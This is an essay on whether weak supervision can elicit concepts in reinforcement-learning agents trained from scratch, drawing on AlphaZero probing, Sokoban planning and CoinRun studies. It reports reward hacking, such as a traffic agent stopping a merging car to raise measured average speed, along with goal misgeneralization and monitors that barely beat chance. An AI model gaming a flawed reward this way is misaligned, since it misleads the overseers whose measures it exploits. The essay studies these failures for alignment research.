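In one traffic simulation, an agent controlled a car joining a motorway. The true aim was mainly to shorten the average journey, but the reward measured average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Large networks learned to stop the car on the slip road. The few cars behind it were stuck, but the many cars already on the motorway drove faster, which raised the average speed.

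Like larger networks, longer training and more precise control also lowered the true reward in some cases. In Riverraid, longer training on a reward that gave too little weight to smooth movement first improved the true reward and then reduced it. In the traffic task, letting the agent control its acceleration more precisely left the flawed reward about the same but lowered the true one.

The flawed and true rewards usually rose and fell together on ordinary behaviour, but agents still exploited some of the flawed ones, so a strong correlation is not enough to make a reward safe. The motorway example is an exception because its two rewards were negatively correlated. Agents did not exploit the flawed reward in pairs with very high correlations, so the quality of a reward still matters a great deal.

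Whether some of the cases count as failures also depends on what one considers the true reward. In the glucose simulation, larger agents reduced patients' health risk, which they were rewarded for, but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because they take the true aim to be lower cost for a patient with little money.

The supervisor in these experiments was a formula that the researchers wrote to be wrong in a particular way. A person might notice the stopped car and object, but someone who looked only at average speed would see steady improvement. The researchers also tried to detect bad behaviour automatically by comparing each agent's actions with those of a smaller, trusted agent. Every detector did little better than chance on at least one task.

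### Recent work on noisy teachers

Some recent experiments with preference-based reinforcement learning use simulated teachers whose errors follow known rules. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) compares two such teachers. One is most likely to err when two clips are almost equally good. It chooses the better clip about 52% of the time when their true rewards differ by 0.1 and about 95% of the time when they differ by 3. The other gives a wrong answer in 10% or 15% of comparisons, however obvious the right answer is.

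The first teacher's errors follow the same formula that reward models use to predict preferences. Given enough comparisons, a suitable reward model could therefore learn the true reward and choose the better clip more reliably than the teacher. A learner without pretraining could exceed its supervisor's judgement this way because the errors don't reflect a consistent false preference. The second teacher's wrong answers are harder to handle, but no consistent reward explains them either.

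Real people's mistakes may follow a pattern. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces simulated non-expert teachers whose errors depend on features of the behaviour they compare. A reward model can learn such errors if they amount to a consistent preference for the wrong feature.

Another possible supervisor is a pretrained model that can interpret images. According to *TREND* (2025), up to 40% of such a model's comparisons can be wrong. The paper's method filters out unreliable comparisons and raised an agent's success rate at opening a drawer by more than 40%. The method also gives the agent a few expert demonstrations, so the noisy comparisons alone don't account for the result. Any pretrained concepts in the comparisons come from the supervisor rather than the agent, the reverse of what Burns and colleagues studied.

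### Skill and judgement

A coach who can't do a backflip can teach a gymnast to do one if the coach can tell which attempts are better. Similarly, in most of the successes above, the supervisor judged the agent's behaviour, and the agent learned to meet the supervisor's standard better than the supervisor could demonstrate.

To exceed a supervisor's judgement, an agent would have to choose plan A, the better plan, even though the supervisor scores plan B higher, and nothing in the reward favours that choice. The agent might still choose A if it can't find B, or if the reward model has smoothed out the supervisor's error, as may have happened with the crowd workers' errors on Beam Rider. The reward model won't smooth out a consistent error unless something makes the truth easier to learn than the error.

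Weak-to-strong generalization requires the student to be right where its supervisor is wrong. An agent that outplays its supervisor may have learned only to do what the supervisor already recognised as good, so its success isn't evidence that weak supervision would work for tasks that people can't judge.

None of these successes required concepts from pretraining. The reward models learned what they needed from a few dozen to a few thousand comparisons. Ibarz and colleagues tried starting the reward model with part of a network pretrained on photographs, and found only a slight benefit on a few games. Photographs have little in common with Atari screens, so this is weak evidence against the usefulness of pretraining in general.

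The tasks were also unusually easy to judge. A reward model can learn to recognise speed, an upright posture or a ball being hit from short clips, but a statement's honesty may have no such visible sign. Rahman and colleagues found that language models' success with weak rewards depended heavily on their training before reinforcement learning.

A reward model might avoid this problem by using concepts that the agent has learned. Ibarz and colleagues tried copying the agent's weights into the reward model, and also tried sharing weights between the two networks, reasoning that both had to process the same screens. Both changes made training unstable.

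## Which concepts does an agent trained from scratch form, and could weak labels elicit them?

Suppose an agent masters chess by playing against itself. A weak player then labels positions by whether White's king is safe, and researchers train the agent's network on those labels. If the network ended up judging king safety better than the weak player, weak-to-strong generalization would have occurred in a student with no earlier training on human data. The agent's original reward, for winning, is exact, so errors enter only later, through the labels on king safety.

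On the elicitation account, this could work only if the network had already formed a concept of king safety while learning to win. The labels would also have to fit that concept better than any other concept that was as easy to use. There is good evidence that agents form such concepts, at least in games, but much less evidence that weak labels would elicit the right one.

### Human concepts in AlphaZero

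DeepMind's AlphaZero starts with random weights and learns chess by playing against itself, without training on games between people. Its network takes a position and estimates the result of the game and the probability of each move. Monte Carlo tree search uses these estimates to explore possible continuations. The network then trains to predict the moves the search explored most and the results of the games.

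McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, 2021) tested whether AlphaZero's network forms the concepts that human players use. They took some concepts from Stockfish 8, a chess program with hand-written rules for scoring features such as king safety, threats and mobility (how freely the pieces can move). They wrote 116 more, including forks, pins and features of the pawn structure. They calculated each concept's value in positions from human games, then trained linear probes to predict these values from the network's layers at many stages of training. Each layer produces 16,384 numbers, and a penalty restricted each probe to a small share of them.

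Many of the concepts became readable during training. For Stockfish's overall score, R² was very low at first and began to rise substantially after 16,000 of the million training steps. By step 64,000, it exceeded 0.75 in layers from about the middle of the network onwards. R² for many other concepts began to rise at around step 32,000. A second training run produced very similar results. The architecture stayed the same throughout, so these concepts became readable because the network was learning to win.

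Some of the concepts concern the opponent's options. For example, a probe could predict whether the opponent was threatening checkmate, so the network had learned to look at least one move ahead. Early in training, the network's estimate of who was winning depended mainly on material, meaning the pieces each side had left. King safety and mobility became important predictors of that estimate only relatively late.

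AlphaZero's input shows which squares each type of piece occupies, so it never had to learn to tell a bishop from a knight. An agent that saw the board through a camera would have to learn this too.

The probes could hardly read some concepts at any stage, and many of these concerned pawns. The network may not have formed these concepts, or the probes may have missed them, because pawns usually outnumber other pieces and a probe restricted to a few numbers may miss information spread over many squares. Other concepts, including Stockfish's scores for threats, were easiest to read in the early layers and much harder to read later. A student trained on weak labels through a classifier on the last layer could therefore miss a concept that the network had computed earlier.

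### When the network's concept differs from the supervisor's

A probe that predicts a human concept well may be reading a slightly different concept. McGrath and colleagues looked at the positions where their probe for Stockfish's score was most wrong. In 12 of these positions, the probe rated White's prospects higher than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen. Many were halfway through an exchange of queens.

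The difference may come from how the two programs search. Stockfish searches further when pieces are being exchanged, so its scoring rules don't need to anticipate the next capture. But AlphaZero's search can stop halfway through an exchange, so its network benefits from anticipating the next capture.

If weak labels approximated Stockfish's score, the student might end up using AlphaZero's version of the concept instead. This would hardly matter in chess, where players can check who wins. It would matter more if a supervisor wanted honest answers and the nearest concept in the network differed from honesty in cases the supervisor couldn't check.

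### Concepts that people did not have

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for concepts in AlphaZero that human players lacked. Their method compares the continuation that AlphaZero preferred with worse ones that its search had considered. It looks for a direction $v$ in the network's representation that satisfies

$$v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-} \quad \text{for every move } t$$

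Here $z_t^{+}$ and $z_t^{-}$ are the representations after $t$ moves of the preferred continuation and of a worse one. For example, if $v$ measured how active White's pieces were, they would be at least as active in the preferred continuation as in the worse one at every step. Among the directions that satisfy the condition, the method favours one that uses few of the network's activations. It can also reverse the inequality to find concepts that AlphaZero avoids.

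To filter the many candidate concepts, Schut and colleagues took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the final version's moves in positions illustrating a concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others, which eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They then compared the rest with human games and removed 27.1% of them for not being new enough.

For the concepts that passed, briefly training the earlier network on a small set of examples brought it to a level that would otherwise have taken 10,000 to 100,000 rounds of self-play training. The labels came from a stronger network, so this was not weak-to-strong generalization, but it suggests that a network trained without human data can learn a complicated concept from a few well-chosen examples.

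Four chess grandmasters then tried to learn some of the concepts. They solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four improved, but the numbers are small. The percentages correspond to 12 puzzles per test for the first three players and 16 for the fourth. The fourth player solved only one more puzzle in the second test than in the first. The study also had no control group, so some of the improvement may have come from practice or easier puzzles in the second test.

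In one of the puzzles, AlphaZero provoked a small weakness in Black's pawns that would make a later queen sacrifice work. The grandmaster shown this puzzle chose a more natural developing move. Schut and colleagues suggest that human players rely on general principles, such as bringing the king to safety early, while AlphaZero is freer to depart from them.

These grandmasters would have been poor supervisors for the new concepts, since they matched AlphaZero's move in about 13 of 52 puzzles before they saw its solutions. If their mistakes came from shared principles, the mistakes would also be systematic, so a student would be more likely to copy them. A concept that nobody understands is therefore hard to elicit with human labels, even if the network represents it clearly.

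### Does the agent use the concept?

A probe can detect information that plays no part in an agent's decisions. It may also detect something that usually accompanies the concept instead of the concept itself, as McGrath and colleagues acknowledge. One way to check for these problems is to change the representation and see whether the agent's behaviour changes accordingly.

When Schut and colleagues moved AlphaZero's representation of a position slightly in the direction of an established chess theme, the network solved more puzzles that depended on that theme. The improvement was greatest for the directions that best separated positions with the theme from those without it.

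*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) describes a more detailed test with Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Planning ahead helps because pushing a box into the wrong place can make the puzzle impossible to solve. The agent learned from reward over 250 million moves. It was *model-free*, meaning its designers gave it no separate component for predicting the effects of its actions.

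Bush and colleagues guessed that the agent would represent two facts about each square of the board: the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square, if it ever did, and the direction in which it would next push a box off the square. Linear probes predicted both much better from the agent's internal activity than from the board alone. The predictions formed a route for the agent and its boxes, and the routes improved when the researchers made the agent wait for five steps before moving.

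They then built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long route. To make the agent take the long route, they added the probe's direction for "never" to squares on the short route and its direction for the desired move to the start of the long route. For comparison, they repeated the experiment with random directions. The table shows how often the agent solved the level by the long route.

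| Layer changed | Agent's route, probe | Agent's route, random | Box's route, probe | Box's route, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

This is strong evidence that the agent uses these concepts to choose its moves. The timing also supports this, because in checkpoints from the first 50 million moves of training, the agent reliably benefited from extra time to think only once the probes could decode its plans well.

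People can still disagree about how a network uses such representations. Research on Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, found that it represents future moves and relies on these representations to choose its move. *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* disputes the further conclusion that the network has learned to search.

A concept can be elicited even if it does not affect the agent's existing behaviour, because a new classifier can use any information it can extract. The classifiers trained on AlexNet's labels did this with DINO's image features. But a concept the agent already relies on is probably represented strongly, which would make it easier for further training to use. The experiments on AlphaZero and Sokoban do not test elicitation with weak labels, because they used correct labels to find the concepts.

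### Which concept would the labels select?

Even if a network encodes king safety clearly, the labels may fit another concept. AlphaZero's network also estimates who is winning, and this estimate is very easy to use because it is one of the network's two outputs. Suppose that in 80% of positions, White is either winning with a safe king or not winning with an unsafe one.

If the supervisor judges king safety correctly 75% of the time and its errors are random, a student that uses king safety will agree with 75% of the labels, compared with 65% for a student that uses "White is winning". Training on these labels therefore favours king safety, and the student could become much more accurate than its supervisor.

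Now suppose the supervisor calls White's king safe whenever White is winning. Its labels are 80% accurate, which is better than before, but they fit "White is winning" perfectly. The student would probably learn that concept and do no better than its supervisor, even though it already had a better concept of king safety.

An exact reward can also fail to distinguish between two concepts. Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a video game that rewards only reaching a coin (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021). In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent usually ran past it to the end. It could still avoid obstacles and enemies, but it was pursuing the wrong goal. The researchers call this *goal misgeneralization*.

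The agent had two parts, one that chose actions and one that estimated future reward. The estimates were high near the end of the level, and a coin's presence made no noticeable difference. Although both parts learned from the same games, the part that estimated reward learned to value the end wall, and the part that chose actions learned to move right. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the estimated reward was highest just before it, but the agent ran through it in all 114 trials.

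An agent's built-in tendencies can determine which feature it pursues when the reward fits more than one. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, so the reward never distinguished colour from shape. When they then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it went to the gem 89% of the time.

More varied training reduced the problem. CoinRun agents pursued the coin much more reliably when it was randomly placed in 2% of training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reproduced the original failure and found that varying the coin's position within the last 20% of the level in training was enough for agents to find it anywhere. The agents could evidently learn to recognise the coin once doing so improved their reward.

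Weak labels would need similar examples. Suppose a supervisor labels 1,000 recordings as successes or failures, and "reached the coin" and "reached the end" give different answers for only 20 of them. If the supervisor judges by the coin but makes random mistakes 10% of the time, its labels will match the coin in about 18 of those 20 cases. If it instead judges by whether the agent reached the end, its labels will match the end in all 20. Unlabelled experience might help in such cases. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent learned the intended goal after further training in levels where the coin was away from the end, without any reward information from those levels.

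### Do different learners form the same concepts?

Research on AlphaZero gives some reason to doubt Burns and colleagues' warning that abilities learned through reinforcement learning may be harder to elicit. Schut and colleagues needed only about 10 examples to find directions for simple concepts, such as the presence of a particular piece. For strategic themes, the directions ranked new pairs of positions correctly about 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. However, they used correct labels and did not compare AlphaZero with a network pretrained on human games.

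John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has a more optimistic view. In his natural abstraction hypothesis, he proposes that different learners tend to form similar concepts because the world makes some ways of summarising it more useful than others. Burns and colleagues mention the hypothesis as a reason why some concepts in neural networks might be easier to elicit. If it is true of concepts such as honesty, an agent might form them without reading any human writing.

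Games provide some evidence that agents trained from scratch can form human concepts. McGrath and colleagues found human chess concepts in a network that had never seen human play. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, the Go program AlphaGo Zero discovered standard corner openings by itself, as well as strategies outside traditional Go knowledge.

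This evidence is limited because people and these programs were playing the same games with the same aim, so they had reason to find the same things useful. McGrath and colleagues also looked mainly for concepts that people had already named. Researchers who have looked for differences have found some, including the concepts that Schut and colleagues taught to grandmasters and the two goals inside a single CoinRun agent.

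Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might work, is more pessimistic about systems built on reinforcement learning. He argues that much of language models' resemblance to people comes from imitating human text, and that learning from reward does not produce the same resemblance. AlphaZero is only a partial counterexample. It formed human concepts about chess, but nothing in its training concerned people, so it provides little evidence about whether an agent would learn what people mean or want.

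### Are useful concepts the ones that form?

One conjecture that would reconcile much of this evidence is that an agent trained from scratch forms the concepts that help it earn reward, but may not form others, such as a concept of what a person intends. This is inferred from experiments designed for other purposes, and nobody has directly tested whether it predicts how an agent responds to weak labels.

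The Sokoban agent fits the conjecture, since planning helps to solve the puzzles. CoinRun suggests refining it, because the coin was the only source of reward, but in training an agent could collect it by running to the right. Whether an agent forms a concept seems to depend on how much the concept adds to what the agent can already use, not on how closely it is related to the reward.

However, an agent may not form a concept even when it would be useful. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) cites an argument by Zhou and Riis that agents like AlphaZero can become strong at some games without discovering the structure that perfect play requires. The problem is worst in impartial games, where both players have the same available moves.

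A concept can be extremely useful and still be too hard to learn from wins and losses, as the impartial game Nim shows. Players take turns removing any number of counters from one pile, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The player to move loses against perfect play if, when the pile sizes are written in binary, every column contains an even number of ones, as with piles of 1, 2 and 3. Removing a single counter can change the result of this check, so there is no gradual trend for a network to follow.

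A concept can also be readable from a network without being useful to it. The positions of the pieces are easy to read from AlphaZero's network whether or not they matter, because they are in its input. An agent with cameras and microphones would likewise carry some information about people, even if its reward never depended on them, but it would not necessarily encode their intentions in a form that a simple classifier could read.

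An agent might form a concept of intention if its reward depended on people. For example, a household robot that had to fetch things before anyone asked would do better if it could predict what people wanted. But if its reward came from their approval, it would also benefit from predicting what they would approve of, including when they were mistaken. This training could produce both the concept that the labels are meant to elicit and a rival concept that fits the labels better.

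### Learning to predict without human text

Some agents also learn a model of their environment, which gives them another source of concepts. MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero, learns such a model and uses it to search through possible moves. Its model has to predict only what matters for choosing moves, such as rewards and the value of a position. The Dreamer agents also train their models to reconstruct what they observe.

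This makes Dreamer more like a pretrained network. A CoinRun agent that learns only from reward can ignore the coin if it is always beside the end wall, but one that has to predict the next image must represent the coin well enough to predict its appearance. It might still treat the coin and the wall as one object if it never saw them apart, so it would also need varied experience.

What an agent learned to predict may matter more for elicitation than whether it had a separate pretraining stage. Modeling a chessboard doesn't require a concept of honesty, but predicting years of video and sound from a busy household might require something close to one, because people behave differently when they are lying. It is unknown whether an agent trained this way would form a clear concept of honesty.

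The distinction between agents with and without a model is also not clear-cut. The Sokoban agent had no explicit model, but it learned to predict the long-term effects of its actions. Bush and colleagues note that agents of this type outperform MuZero at Sokoban.

### The advantage of not knowing the supervisor

An agent trained from scratch would start without a model of what a person would say, so it might be less likely to become a human simulator. If a person's mistakes came from half-remembered advice or misleading wording, those mistakes might look almost random to the agent and average out.

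The students that Burns and colleagues trained may have had no special ability to predict their supervisors' errors. In this respect, they may be closer to an agent trained from scratch than to a future language model. But pretraining leakage makes the same experiments a worse guide to agents trained from scratch.

The advantage disappears if the supervisor's mistakes follow a pattern the agent already encodes. Suppose a beginner always labels the side with more material as winning. McGrath and colleagues found that AlphaZero's later layers encode the difference in material compactly, so a student built on that network could reproduce all the beginner's errors without any concept of a beginner. The agent could also learn to predict its supervisor during training, given enough labels.

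### The missing experiment

A non-exhaustive literature search found no weak-to-strong experiment on an agent trained from scratch. The closest match was *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025), which tests language models on three interactive tasks. A weak model attempts each task several times, and a strong model learns from both the failed and successful attempts. The method organises the attempts into a tree so that the strong model can compare them.

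Students trained this way did better than their supervisors. In ScienceWorld, a simulated environment for science tasks, the student outperformed one of the models meant as a ceiling. Weak-to-strong generalization can therefore occur when models take a series of actions, as well as when they answer questions. But the students, including Llama3-8B, were pretrained language models, so they may have already learned the relevant concepts in pretraining.

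Today's reasoning models do not fill the gap either. DeepSeek-R1, which Bush and colleagues describe as a language model whose reasoning abilities come primarily from reinforcement learning, was pretrained first. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton argue that future agents will learn mainly from their own experience. But one of their examples, the mathematics system AlphaProof, began with proofs written by people. A system that learns mostly from experience can therefore still get many of its first concepts from human data.
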